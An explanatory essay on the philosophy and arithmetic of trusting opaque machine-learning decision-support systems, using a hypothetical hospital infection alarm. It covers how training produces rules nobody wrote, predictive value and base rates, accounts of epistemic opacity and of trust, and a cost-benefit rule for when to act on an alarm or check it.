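# Trusting machine-learning decision-support systems that their developers cannot fully explain

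## How a decision-support system learns its rules, and what its developers cannot explain

A decision-support system is software that recommends, scores or warns while a person makes the decision. Hospitals use systems that read a patient's measurements and sound an alarm when an infection looks likely. Banks use scores for the risk that a borrower will default, some judges see a score for the risk that a defendant will offend again, and recruiters use software that ranks applications. Each system has a developer, who builds and tests it; a user, who receives the output and decides what to do with it; and a person affected by that decision, such as the patient, borrower or defendant. One person can fill two of these roles, as when someone consults a symptom-checking app about their own rash, but usually the roles fall to different people, who know very different amounts about the software.

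In older decision-support systems, experts wrote the rules down and anyone could read them. Many current systems use rules that a training procedure extracted from past cases. The developers can often show that the outputs tend to be right, but can say little about why the system produced a particular output. Whether a doctor or a loan officer can rationally trust such a system depends a good deal on what exactly the developers can't explain.

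### Rules that people wrote

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, was an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from rules recording specialists' knowledge. It advised doctors on diagnosing and treating infectious diseases. The doctor typed in the patient's symptoms, history and the results of easy laboratory tests, and the program applied its rules to them. A University of Hong Kong teaching page, *MYCIN*, reproduces Rule 050 in code and in English. Under this rule, if the infection is a primary bacteraemia (bacteria in the bloodstream), the culture came from a normally sterile site, and the organism probably entered through the gut, there is suggestive evidence (strength 0.7) that the organism is bacteroides, a common gut bacterium.

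The 0.7 is a certainty factor, part of a scheme for weighing evidence that Shortliffe (1976) set out in *Computer-Based Medical Consultations*, the book version of his dissertation. The program was designed to explain its decisions. The book's contents list includes this ability among the program's "acceptability criteria", along with a separate section on translating rules into English. So a doctor who got odd advice could read the rule behind it and disagree, perhaps because the gut infections on this ward usually involve something else. A person had also chosen the 0.7, so colleagues could ask that person where it came from, though the answer might be unimpressive.

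Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) recall in *Rule-Based Expert Systems* that MYCIN's development was slow and did not always move forward. Much of the appeal of machine learning is that nobody has to work with specialists to write the rules.

### Rules that come from training

The developer of a machine-learning system collects past cases with known outcomes rather than writing rules about bacteroides or anything else. The developer also picks a type of mathematical formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or, in many models, weights. Training repeats the same steps for each case. The formula takes data from the case, such as a patient's temperature, pulse and blood counts, and uses its current weights to make a prediction. The training procedure compares the prediction with what happened to the patient, and the difference is the error. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction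 that would have made the error smaller.

A formula with only two inputs shows how simple the process is. The inputs are degrees of fever and whether the pulse is raised (1 for yes, 0 for no), and both weights start at 0.1. The first patient in the records had 2 degrees of fever and a raised pulse. The weighted sum is 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.3, which a standard squashing function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns into a 0.57 probability of blood infection. This patient did have a blood infection, so the correct answer was 1 and the error is 0.43. A common rule adds to each weight the error times the input times a small step size, here 0.1. The fever weight rises to 0.185 and the pulse weight to 0.143. With the new weights, the same patient gets a probability of 0.63, which is slightly closer to the correct answer. A computer repeats this over thousands or millions of cases until the errors stop shrinking.

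Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, puts the aim in general terms. Some unknown function f links the inputs X to the outcomes Y, and training searches for a function f̂ that approximates it. It does so by minimising the average of a loss L, which measures how far each prediction lies from the truth:

R(f̂) = E[ L( f̂(X), Y ) ]

The average covers the population of cases that the training data came from. The formula includes nothing about medicine or reasons, so any set of weights that lowers the average is acceptable.

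Deep neural networks, the models behind most of the recent advances in machine learning, combine a huge number of calculations like the toy one. As *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) describes them, these networks consist of units arranged in layers, with hidden layers between the input and the output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its incoming signals and passes a signal on if the sum exceeds a threshold. A network counts as deep if it has at least two hidden layers, and the largest networks have hundreds of billions of connections. Training follows the same loop but uses back-propagation, which works backwards from the error through the layers to find how each weight contributed to it.

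It is easy to see what 0.185 means in the two-weight formula, where more fever gives a higher probability. A weight in the middle of a network can't be interpreted this way, because its effect on the output depends on thousands of other weights.

### What the developers can measure

A formula with enough weights can fit its training cases by something close to memorising them, so a good fit there proves little. Developers therefore hold some cases back, run the finished system on them, and count. The held-back cases are the test set. Suppose the test set for an infection alarm contains 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill with the infection and 900 are not, and the counts come out like this:

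| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not ill | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients for whom the alarm sounds, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of the other patients for whom it stays silent, here 810 of 900, also 90%. Both are calculated from the patients' true condition, which the doctor doesn't know. A doctor who sees an alarm needs its predictive value, the share of patients with an alarm who are ill. Of the 180 alarms, 90 were true, so an alarm is right only half the time, even though the system is 90% accurate overall. The absence of an alarm is much better evidence, since 810 of the 820 patients without one, close to 99%, were free of the infection.

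The surprise comes from the size of the group that isn't ill. A tenth of 900 people is as many as nine tenths of 100. If p is the share of patients who are ill, then

predictive value of an alarm = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

and p has nothing to do with the software. Move the same alarm to a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 are ill, keep sensitivity and specificity at 90%, and it yields 9 true alarms and 99 false ones. An alarm there is right about 8% of the time.

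Reliability, the share of correct outputs over a stated range of cases, is 900 out of 1,000 in the original example, or 90% again. This figure can mislead, because an alarm that never sounds would also be correct for 900 of these patients. Most such systems compute a score and sound the alarm when it reaches a cut-off, which developers can adjust. A lower cut-off detects more ill patients but also causes more false alarms.

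### Every number visible, the decision still not understood

The alarm's developers know which records were used in training and what objective the procedure minimised. They chose the architecture, meaning the arrangement of units and connections, and they can print every weight. They also know how the alarm behaved on the test set. Fleisher says that programmers know all the fundamental details of this sort but, in some sense, still don't know why the system behaves as it does or why it succeeds. The alarm's developers can't explain why its weights turn the measurements of the patient in bed 12 into an alarm, at least not in terms that would mean anything to a doctor.

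Developers may be unable to explain a system even when nothing about it is hidden. A comparison of three hypothetical models, all derived by a hospital from the same records, shows this.

A small decision tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient's temperature is above 38.5°C and, if so, whether the white-cell count is above a certain value. With up to three questions on each path, the chart has at most eight endpoints. A doctor can see the whole chart at once and follow one patient's path in seconds. The questions and cut-offs come from training, so some may be odd, but anyone reading the chart can spot those.

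Developers often get better accuracy by training 500 trees, each on a slightly different sample of the records, and taking a vote (an ensemble; this type goes by the name of random forest). Suppose each path now involves ten comparisons. One patient's result then takes 5,000 of them, or about seven hours at five seconds each. At the end a very persistent doctor has 500 verdicts, perhaps 310 for infection and 190 against, and a readable path behind every one. What she doesn't have is an account of why the vote went 310 to 190, or of what would have flipped it. Duede, who takes the terms from the philosopher John Zerilli, calls such models intelligible in their parts and unfathomable as a whole. (He also calls random forests linear, which is a slip, but the point survives it.)

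A tiny neural network with 30 input measurements, two hidden layers of 100 units each, and one output has 30 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 = 13,100 connections. Calculating one patient's result by hand would therefore take 13,100 multiplications, or about 18 hours at the same pace. Someone could do this and get the right final number, but the intermediate results, such as 0.37 at unit 64 of the second layer, wouldn't be temperatures, diagnoses, or anything else that textbooks have a word for.

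Creel makes the same observation about networks that classify images in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Someone with the input and the weights could trace every unit's response through to the final classification and still not know why the network had classified the image correctly or how much each unit had contributed. Creel explains this by distinguishing the learning algorithm from the learned one. People wrote the learning algorithm and understand it, but no one wrote the learned algorithm, which is whatever procedure the trained weights carry out.

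Developers cannot fully explain a network partly because nobody knows which features of the world its components track. Fleisher calls this link uncertainty, a term taken from the philosopher Emily Sullivan. Fleisher doubts that identifying the features would entirely settle the matter, because they are likely to be complicated composites that look arbitrary to people. For example, developers might find that a unit responds to falling platelet counts, but only in patients over sixty whose blood reached the laboratory before noon. This would not help them understand the system much.

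A small decision tree can sometimes be used instead of a network. Fleisher reports the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's argument that simple models come close to the accuracy of networks for many purposes, and agrees that where they do, there is strong reason to prefer them. But many developers think networks are clearly better at tasks such as visual recognition. If they are right, a hospital that insists on the tree for those tasks will have more missed or mistaken diagnoses.

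### What "opaque" means

The philosophical vocabulary for this problem comes from a debate about computer simulation. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, argued that computational science moves humans away from the centre of knowledge production, since no human can examine and justify every element of the computation behind an output. He defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t when X does not know, at t, all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially epistemically opaque to X when X could not possibly know them all, given the kind of creature X is. A program can therefore be opaque to a doctor but not to an engineer, and an engineer can come to understand a program that was once opaque to her. If the opacity is essential, further study cannot remove it.

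In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) treat the computation as an argument for its output, so the relevant elements are the steps of a justification. A process is opaque to X when X does not have access to all of these steps and cannot survey them. X may lack access because the machine produces and discards steps faster than anyone can follow, or produces more of them than anyone can remember. Even with full access, X may be unable to survey the steps, because surveying means checking them, and the checking has to end at some point. Someone who knows a processor's circuits and writes a machine-code program to display "hello world" can justify every step of its execution. Nobody can do this for a large simulation, because human lifespans and mental capacity are too limited, so most computational science is essentially opaque to people.

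In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) thinks both definitions are too narrow. He argues that Humphreys's definition faces a dilemma about the size of the elements. If an element is something large, such as the complete state of the model at one moment, there are few enough elements for a scientist to know them, so the simulation isn't opaque. If an element is a single addition, there are far too many to know, but it's doubtful that each one is relevant to anything. He grants that Durán and Formanek escape the dilemma, because no way of dividing up the computation makes the whole of it checkable by hand. But opacity is then just the impossibility of checking the calculation by hand. Simulation engineers have known about this problem for decades, and they get round it by running the program on problems with known solutions.

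Beisbart's better objection is a thought experiment about a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every relevant computation in a simulation. She may still fail to see that a variable went above 1 *because* of the values that it and two others had one step earlier. She may also not know what would have happened if one of the computations had gone differently. Susan lacks understanding, which requires grasping connections and being able to reason about nearby cases that didn't occur. He therefore proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

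Anyone who works through the 13,100 multiplications is in Susan's position. Someone with a couple of free days can access and check the steps of that little network, so it hardly counts as opaque by Durán and Formanek's standard, yet the alarm is as puzzling as before. Beisbart's version therefore fits learned systems better, even though he wrote it for simulations. It also matches the questions a doctor would naturally ask, such as whether the alarm would have sounded if the patient had been ten years younger.

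Learned systems are, if anything, harder to explain than simulations. Beisbart points out that a climate scientist can at least know why an outcome arose by citing the model's starting conditions, its equations, and tests that suggest the program solves them properly. People wrote those equations and know what the terms stand for, but a network that has learned to predict infections contains no equations of infection.

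### Secrecy, lack of training, complexity

People can fail to understand an algorithm for reasons unrelated to machine learning. Fleisher follows Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification, which separates three sources of opacity. One is secrecy, as when the owners of the sentencing tool COMPAS kept its code as a trade secret. Another is lack of technical training, which makes even a simple algorithm unreadable to most of the people it affects. The third is complexity, or more exactly the mismatch between optimisation over a very large number of dimensions and the way people reason. Disclosure removes secrecy, and teaching or a good plain-language account does much to make up for lack of training, but neither does much about complexity. Because complexity remains after both remedies, trust in learned systems is a philosophical problem as well as a matter of company policy.

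Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, asks to whom the system is opaque. In what he calls shallow opacity, only the person affected doesn't know the reasons for a decision. For example, a bank tells an applicant that "the system has decided" but could find out why if it cared to. In standard or "black box" opacity, the analysts don't know either. In "deep opacity", they could not find out even with their best efforts. All three may feel the same to a refused applicant, but the differences matter a great deal to the loan officer, because under shallow opacity she can ask someone for the reasons.

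Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules that take inputs to outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Each can be present without the others, and Creel gives examples. Physicists who compared two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB, on the same model discovered coding errors, including problems with integration, that their field had missed for lack of structural transparency. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the program won't reveal this. Reading the program also won't show that a reoffending score rests on racially skewed arrest records, because that requires knowing how the data came about.

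Creel also warns that a program written entirely by people can still be functionally opaque. Climate models, for example, grow over many years as scientists add components and patch them to work together, and the patches ("kludges") often have no principled reason behind them. MYCIN's readable rules made it possible to understand the program but didn't guarantee that anyone did.

A neural network mainly lacks transparency at the functional level, which concerns the rule it has learned. Duede argues that networks lack structural transparency as well, because nobody can see how the weights implement the rule. Creel's discussion allows that people can know this in a limited sense, by tracing a small network unit by unit. The two seem to disagree mostly about what counts as knowing. In practice, a hospital can improve transparency at some levels but not others. For example, a log that shows a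 potassium reading in the wrong units usefully improves run transparency, even if the rule that used the reading remains just as unclear.

Opacity also comes in degrees. Humphreys allowed for partial opacity in a footnote, and San Pedro complains in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that the debate has mostly treated opacity as all or nothing. A process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and it can become less opaque to the same person after a month of study. Two processes can also differ in how opaque they are to one person, as the tree, the forest and the network do. San Pedro adds that a person's capacities limit how far study can help, so some processes will always remain partly opaque to them. "The developers can't explain it" therefore nearly always means that they can explain only part of it, and how much they can explain varies from system to system.

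### An explanation, or a good record

The infection alarm has sounded for a patient, and a doctor has to decide what to do. Can she rationally trust the alarm when nobody can fully explain it?

One answer is that trust needs an explanation. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) imagine a bank telling a refused applicant that the algorithm's output was "no". They think this is a reason of a sort, like telling a child who wants more candy "Because I said so", but it gives no insight into how the decision was made. They conclude that a robust and correct procedure is never enough by itself, either for the person who uses a system's advice to make a decision or for the person the decision concerns. Creel focuses more on errors, arguing that there is often no independent way to check a computed result, so access to the process that produced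 it may be the best chance of catching a mistake.

Duede takes a middle position, in which the harm from opacity depends on how the output is used. He describes mathematicians who trained a network to predict one property of knots from others. Its accuracy was roughly 0.78, compared with about 0.25 by chance, which convinced them that the properties were connected and helped them formulate a conjecture. The network's opacity did no harm because the justification of the conjecture did not depend on the network. Duede considers medical diagnosis different, because when the output itself is the basis of a high-stakes decision, the inability to say why the model gave it can raise reasonable doubt about the decision. But a doctor who responds to an alarm by ordering a blood culture and waiting for the result is using the alarm much as the mathematicians used their network. The doubt applies when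 the patient is too sick to wait and she starts treatment on the alarm alone.

On a rival view, which Durán and Formanek call computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing the results of a process they can't survey when they have good evidence that it is reliable. A similar question arises with scientific instruments. Humphreys notes that philosophers have long disputed whether users must know what happens between an instrument's input and its display to know that the display is accurate. Plenty of people read a digital thermometer correctly without knowing how it works.

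The dispute matters when a doctor has to judge a single alarm. She knows from the record that 90 of 180 alarms were true, but she cannot tell from it whether this one is. People who want an explanation expect it to help her here, for instance by showing that the alarm depended on a blood count she knows to be a laboratory error. People who are content with the record can reply that she can already act on a 50% chance that the alarm is true, which is easily enough to justify a blood culture and probably too little to justify an operation. On their view, an explanation is worth having only if doctors who have it sort true alarms from false ones better than doctors who don't.

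## What trust is, and when it is rational

A doctor can act on an infection alarm without trusting it. If her hospital requires a blood culture after every alarm, she may order one even though she thinks the software is poor. Philosophers who disagree about whether anyone should trust an opaque system often mean different things by "trust", and clarifying what they mean resolves some of the disagreement.

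### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Relying on a system means acting on its output, whatever one thinks of it. Trust is reliance combined with an attitude. Trustworthiness is whatever property makes a person or thing deserve trust.

Someone who climbs a ladder relies on it, whether she climbs without a thought or tests each rung because the ladder has been kept in a damp shed. Most people would say that she doesn't trust the ladder if she tests each rung. Whether the ladder is trustworthy depends on the wood, so she can trust a rotten ladder and distrust a sound one. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes a case of misplaced trust in a person. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualifications, and her patients very likely trusted her because they didn't know this. The opposite mistake happens when prejudice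 stops people from trusting someone who deserves it.

Parents who leave a child with a babysitter usually expect her to care what happens to the child, which nobody expects of a ladder. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) imagines a babysitter who decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. She has acted in an untrustworthy way, however good her intentions, because the parents left her in charge of only the child. Baier therefore treats trust as a relation with three places: A trusts B with some valued thing C, and B has some discretion in looking after it. C is easy to forget with software. "The doctors trust the alarm" is incomplete until someone adds what they trust it with, such as deciding whom to test or whom to treat.

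Suppose a hospital orders a clinician to start antibiotics whenever the alarm sounds, but she doubts that the alarm is any good. She relies on the alarm without trusting it. In the hospital's records, her behaviour would look the same as that of a colleague who trusts the system completely, so measuring trust by how often doctors follow advice would wrongly count her as trusting the system.

Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, describe a physician in nearly the reverse position. He has read about a system's good test results and justifiably believes it is trustworthy. He would still like to check its outputs but isn't free to. Ferrario and Loi deny that he trusts the system in the full sense, because his good opinion of it isn't the reason he doesn't check.

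### Goodwill, commitment and the "extra factor"

On Baier's account, trust is reliance on another person's good will, as distinct from their habits, fear or self-interest, and this is why people we trust can betray us. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied only on his regular habits, which they used as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. Baier writes that "we can still rely where we no longer trust." Customers who learn that someone has poisoned food in the local shop may have to go on buying there, and may count on the new security guards to frighten poisoners off.

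Baier's later lectures, *Trust*, describe the belief involved in trust as a belief in the other person's goodwill and competence. *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, by Nguyen, cites Onora O'Neill's counterexample to the goodwill requirement, in which a patient trusts a doctor purely for her professionalism and expects no goodwill. Most later theorists gave up goodwill but kept the idea that trust is an attitude to an agent, meaning a being with motives and commitments of its own. For Karen Jones, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to come through. For Katherine Hawley, trusting people means taking them to have made a commitment and relying on them to keep it, a condition that a surgeon who dislikes her patient can easily meet.

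Durán and Pozzi gather these views under one formula, in which trust is reliance plus an "extra factor". They sort the candidates for the extra factor into three kinds of account:

- Affective accounts require the trusted party to be well disposed towards the person who trusts.
- Normative accounts require an obligation. Durán and Pozzi quote the philosopher Joshua Hatherley, for whom relying on you means predicting how you will behave, while trusting you means judging how you ought to.
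- Rational-choice accounts require only a calculation that the trusted party will probably do what one expects.

An infection alarm has no feelings about patients and no obligations to them. If trust requires the trusted party to have feelings or obligations, doctors who say they trust the alarm are either speaking loosely or mistaken.

### Can anyone trust software?

Several philosophers conclude that it is a mistake to apply the concept of trust to software. Durán and Pozzi present Mark Ryan's argument as a dilemma. Affective and normative accounts of trust fit software only if we pretend that it has human traits. The rational-choice account fits without that pretence, but it describes only reliance, because it can't explain why a breach of trust calls for blame or a feeling of betrayal. Ryan would drop the phrase "trustworthy AI" or replace it with "reliable AI".

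Others add that trusting AI would be a bad idea even if it were possible. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson worries that companies will blame a system's supposed autonomy for harm they caused. Matthew DeCamp and Jon Tilburt fear that talk of trust in AI will weaken the moral kind of trust that patients place in doctors. Bryson's worry is reasonable, since a hospital manager who set an alarm's cut-off too high could blame the alarm for the missed cases. But her concern is who answers for mistakes, and a hospital can let its doctors trust an alarm and still hold the manager responsible.

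The defenders disagree with one another about as much as with Ryan. Georg Starke and colleagues attribute a minimal kind of agency to software. They borrow the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a Berlin door key that can't be removed from the lock until the door is locked, and so helps make people lock up. They argue that if a key can be an agent in this thin sense, so can an AI system. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such thin agency can support the expectations that go with trust. A simpler problem is that if door keys are agents, agency no longer distinguishes the babysitter from the ladder.

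In Philip Nickel's account, a clinician gives a system some of her authority when she lets it help answer a question she used to answer herself, such as how likely a patient is to need intensive care after surgery. She also expects it to work as it should. Nickel places the duty to make sure it does on the designers and developers, so the software doesn't need a conscience. Durán and Pozzi object that this looks like trust in the developers. Margit Sutrop accepts that conclusion and holds that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions responsible for it.

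Sutrop's view is attractive but incomplete. Durán and Pozzi point out that developers can't always foresee what a system that learns will do. Nguyen illustrates the gap better with a climber who wonders whether to trust an old rope. She wants to know whether this rope will hold another fall after all those it has held, not what its manufacturer intended. Similarly, a doctor may trust the alarm's developers completely and still doubt the alarm on a ward whose patients are much older than those in its training data.

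Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, notes that agent-centred accounts of trust also limit our ability to distrust things that aren't agents. If trusting an alarm is a category mistake, then distrusting it presumably is too, and a clinician with good reason to be suspicious of her alarm can't properly say that she distrusts it.

Much of this dispute is about the word "trust". Neither side thinks the alarm wishes the patient well, and Ryan agrees that doctors can rely on software. Whichever side is right, a doctor must still decide when to act on an alarm and when she can stop checking it. The accounts most relevant to her decision define trust by what the trusting person does or stops doing.

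### Trust as not checking

Nguyen describes a form of trust that people can have in objects, which is to rely on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. A person crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes checks the ground before each step. She relies on the ground because she has to step somewhere, but she doesn't trust it. On a pavement, she thinks about other things. If the pavement gives way, she is likely to feel more than disappointment. Nguyen compares this feeling to the betrayal people feel when their own memory or hands fail them, because they had let what they trusted become part of how they act.

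This attitude is a disposition, so it comes in degrees, and a moment of doubt doesn't end it. Nguyen offers it as one form of trust alongside the agent-centred kind. On this view, people need it because their limited minds can't keep everything under review. A doctor trusts the infection alarm in Nguyen's sense when she hears it and reaches for the antibiotics without wondering whether this is one of the false alarms.

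Ferrario and Loi develop a closely related account for medical software. Trust, for them, is reliance with little or no monitoring, where monitoring covers whatever a user does to find out whether an output is right: asking a colleague, looking into the quality of the data, comparing the output with her own diagnosis. In earlier work with Eleonora Viganò, they distinguished relying without monitoring ("simple" trust) from merely believing that a system is trustworthy ("reflective" trust). The full form, "paradigmatic" trust, has both. Crossing the belief with the monitoring gives four sorts of physician:

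| | Checks little | Checks a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a well-founded belief that the system is trustworthy** | Trained physician who has used it often and knows its error patterns | Careful physician who thinks it does what it promises, but only under supervision |
| **Has no such belief** | Enthusiast who went by colleagues' remarks or a pleasant interface | Newcomer who started a few days ago and has never used it |

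On an ordinary day, neither the trained physician nor the enthusiast checks the system, but they came to stop checking in different ways. The careful physician and the newcomer also behave alike, although the careful physician has a fairly good opinion of the system and the newcomer has not yet formed one.

Durán and Pozzi object to simple trust because they don't see why reliance should need constant monitoring when trust does not. People rely on many things without monitoring them, so a doctor who stops watching a system once she is satisfied that it is reliable may still just be relying on it. This seems right about the concept of trust, and it shows that not checking can't be what makes trust morally special. But checked and unchecked reliance have different results, whatever one calls them. A doctor who looks at the patient before acting on each alarm will catch some of the false ones.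 If she stops looking, all 90 of them will lead to treatment.

### Trust that comes from the system's quality

If the system with the pleasant interface happens to be excellent, the enthusiast's trust does no harm. But the enthusiast would have trusted a bad system with the same interface just as much.

Alon Jacovi and colleagues have a name for what is missing, which Ferrario and Loi explain and build on. A "contract", in their sense, is an explicit statement of something a system is supposed to do, such as detecting 90% of infections in adult patients. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping to it, and a user trusts the system if she believes that it will. Her trust is "warranted" if the system's trustworthiness caused it. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "warranted" more loosely, to cover trust that is justified, well-grounded or plausible,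 so the word needs some care.)

The causal definition has the advantage of being testable. Researchers could give one group of doctors an alarm with 90% sensitivity and another group an alarm with an identical screen but 60% sensitivity, and see whether the first group comes to trust its alarm more. If both groups trust their alarms equally, the alarm's quality isn't what produces the trust.

Warranted trust can still be too strong or too weak. Ferrario and Loi point out that trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, and that a causal link between them doesn't justify any particular degree of trust. The doctors in this experiment might trust the better alarm more and still trust both far too much. Ferrario and Loi therefore ask for trust that is justified as well as warranted. This means that the user has good grounds for believing the system is trustworthy, that the system's trustworthiness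 led her to that belief, and that she checks the system less because of that belief.

Trust in a system can be warranted even if nobody can see inside it, provided that somebody has tested it properly and the doctor using it bases her opinion of it on the results. An alarm that works well produces good test results, which give the doctor grounds for a good opinion of it, and that opinion leads her to check less. This reasoning applies to a neural network as well as to a decision tree.

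### Explaining and trusting at the same time

*Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI*, a paper in *Minds and Machines*, argues that the aims of making AI explainable and making it trusted conflict. Many guidelines ask for both and assume that explanations lead to trust. But an explanation improves decisions only if the decision-maker reads it critically, which takes a deliberative attitude, whereas trusting a system, on Nguyen's account, means putting questions about it out of mind. A hospital that wants its doctors to trust the alarm and also to scrutinise the reasons for each alarm asks them to hold incompatible attitudes.

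Ferrario and Loi reach a similar conclusion from their own definition of trust. If a doctor uses an explanation to decide whether a suspicious output is an error, she is monitoring the system. The more she uses explanations this way, the less she trusts the system in their sense.

Checking an alarm strictly conflicts with trusting it only if both happen at once, because trusting it means leaving it unquestioned. Nguyen says that trust can arise out of deliberation. A climber inspects the rope on the ground and then stops thinking about it on the rock face. A doctor could likewise check every alarm for three months, find that nearly all were true, and then stop checking.

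Ferrario and Loi find this reply largely unpersuasive. They argue that past monitoring can't raise the level of trust in those past interactions. They add that explanations can increase later trust only if they helped developers improve the system, and ordinary performance tests would have to confirm the improvement anyway. The first point is true but irrelevant, since the proposal was to check first and trust afterwards. The second is stronger, because a doctor could build up a record of the system's performance without any explanations by comparing its alarms with laboratory results for three months.

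Yet their own example of the trained physician suggests that they have overstated their claim. He stopped monitoring the system after learning its error patterns and discussing its internal logic at length with the engineers who designed it. If those discussions taught him, say, that the alarm depends heavily on a blood test the hospital is about to replace, he learned something he would not have learned from the system's record so far. Some understanding at the start can help a user decide how far to trust a system, even if she never looks at an explanation again.

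A practical problem remains after the logical one is resolved. *Attitudinal Tensions* mainly examines whether explanations still serve their purpose once users trust the system. Suppose the hospital displays an explanation beside every alarm so that doctors can catch the false ones. Doctors who have come to trust the alarm will stop reading the explanations, which will then do little to help them catch false alarms. The paper acknowledges that the explanations may still help investigators trace what went wrong after a malfunction, but this does not help the patient concerned.

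Selective checking partly solves the problem. Because trust in Nguyen's sense can be interrupted without ending, a doctor can generally accept alarms without question and check only when something seems off, for instance when the patient is sitting up and eating lunch. This helps with errors that look odd, but not with a false alarm for a patient who is feverish for some other reason, because nothing about that case would prompt her to check.

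Hospitals can also divide the two attitudes between people, as the paper itself suggests. Ferrario and Loi develop a version of this with the example of a dermatologist whose diagnosis of a skin lesion conflicts with that of a system that is, on average, more accurate than doctors of her experience. She asks for an explanation, and the system highlights the parts of the image that mattered most to its output. These are well away from the lesion, so she follows her own judgement. Because she has monitored the system closely, she has not trusted it on their definition. However, her patient may have more reason to trust the pair of doctor and software. On this view, patients can trust medical AI partly because some of the doctors who use it monitor it rather than trusting it fully.

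The argument depends on the assumption that doctors who read explanations catch more errors than they introduce. A dermatologist who overrode the system whenever its highlights looked strange might well make diagnoses less accurate than if the software were used alone. Ferrario and Loi treat this as an empirical question, and mention that the philosopher Ramón Alvarado is sceptical that physicians can detect such errors.

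### Evidence and stakes

Trust is rational when the evidence shows that a system is good enough for the decision at hand.

The evidence has to support an estimate of how often the system is right for cases like this one. Baier sets a fairly low standard for reasonable trust between people, which requires good grounds for confidence in someone's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will. The weaker condition suits strangers in a library, most of whom are harmless, but it doesn't suit software. If nobody has tested an alarm, having no particular reason to think it is bad gives us very little reason to trust it.

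The stakes matter because trusting an output involves deciding to accept it and act on it. Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that even high accuracy and a clear explanation together are not enough for trust, because this decision also depends on people's interests, goals, resources and aversion to risk. Two people with the same information can therefore rationally make different decisions.

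A little arithmetic shows how this works for the alarm. Let p be the probability that the patient is ill, given everything the doctor knows. Treating a patient who is ill brings a benefit B, compared with leaving her untreated. Treating a patient who is healthy does harm C, through side effects, for example. If the doctor treats, she gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so on average treatment is worthwhile when

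pB − (1 − p)C > 0

Moving the second term across gives pB > (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, and so the rule is to treat when

p > C / (B + C)

Only the ratio of B to C matters, so the doctor has to judge how many times worse it is to leave an ill patient untreated than to treat a healthy one. She doesn't need to measure B or C in any particular unit.

In the original ward, 90 of 180 alarms were true, so p after an alarm is 50%. If the treatment is a short course of a mild antibiotic and the infection is dangerous, B might be 4 and C might be 1. The threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%, so the doctor should treat, for an average gain of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 per alarm. If the treatment is a toxic drug that helps only a little, B might be 1 and C might be 4. The threshold rises to 4/(1 + 4), or 80%, and treating on the alarm alone loses an average of 1.5 per alarm.

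The software has the same weights, record and opacity in both cases. It merits reliance when the doctor is deciding about the mild antibiotic but not when she is deciding about the toxic drug. So it makes little sense to ask whether the alarm is trustworthy without saying for what, which was the point of Baier's third place.

Whether the doctor should act on an alarm depends on the patients as well as the treatment. On the ward where the infection is rare, only about 8% of alarms are true, so p is below even the 20% threshold for the mild antibiotic, and the doctor there shouldn't give it on the alarm alone.

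The rule also shows how much the alarm helps. On the original ward a tenth of patients are ill, so without the alarm p is 10%. That is below the 20% threshold for the mild antibiotic, so the doctor would treat nobody. Treating all 1,000 patients would gain 100 × 4 and lose 900 × 1, a net loss of 500. Treating only the 180 with alarms gains 90 × 4 and loses 90 × 1, a net gain of 270, so the alarm is well worth following even though it is wrong half the time.

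B and C are judgements about outcomes, and a test set doesn't supply them. A patient who dreads side effects may reasonably put C higher than her doctor does. The value of p isn't automatically 50% either, since the doctor may have seen something at the bedside that the software didn't take into account. The rule also assumes that only probabilities and outcomes matter, which some philosophers dispute for high-stakes decisions.

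The doctor can use a similar calculation to decide when to stop checking, which is what trust means for Nguyen and for Ferrario and Loi. Suppose she could check each alarm before treating, the check is always correct, and the time and delay it involves do harm k. Checking would prevent the harm of treating healthy patients, which averages (1 − p)C per alarm. For the mild antibiotic, that is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If k is less than 0.5, she should check first, even though the alarm is good enough to act on when she can't check. When the patient is too sick to wait, k is large, and she should treat at once.

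If the alarm were right 99% of the time, the check would save only 0.01 per alarm, and hardly any check would be worth doing. An imperfect check saves less than a perfect one. If reading an explanation exposes half of the false alarms and never leads the doctor to dismiss a true one, it saves 0.25 per alarm on the original ward. If it sometimes leads her to dismiss a true alarm, each such mistake loses the benefit of treatment, which is 4.

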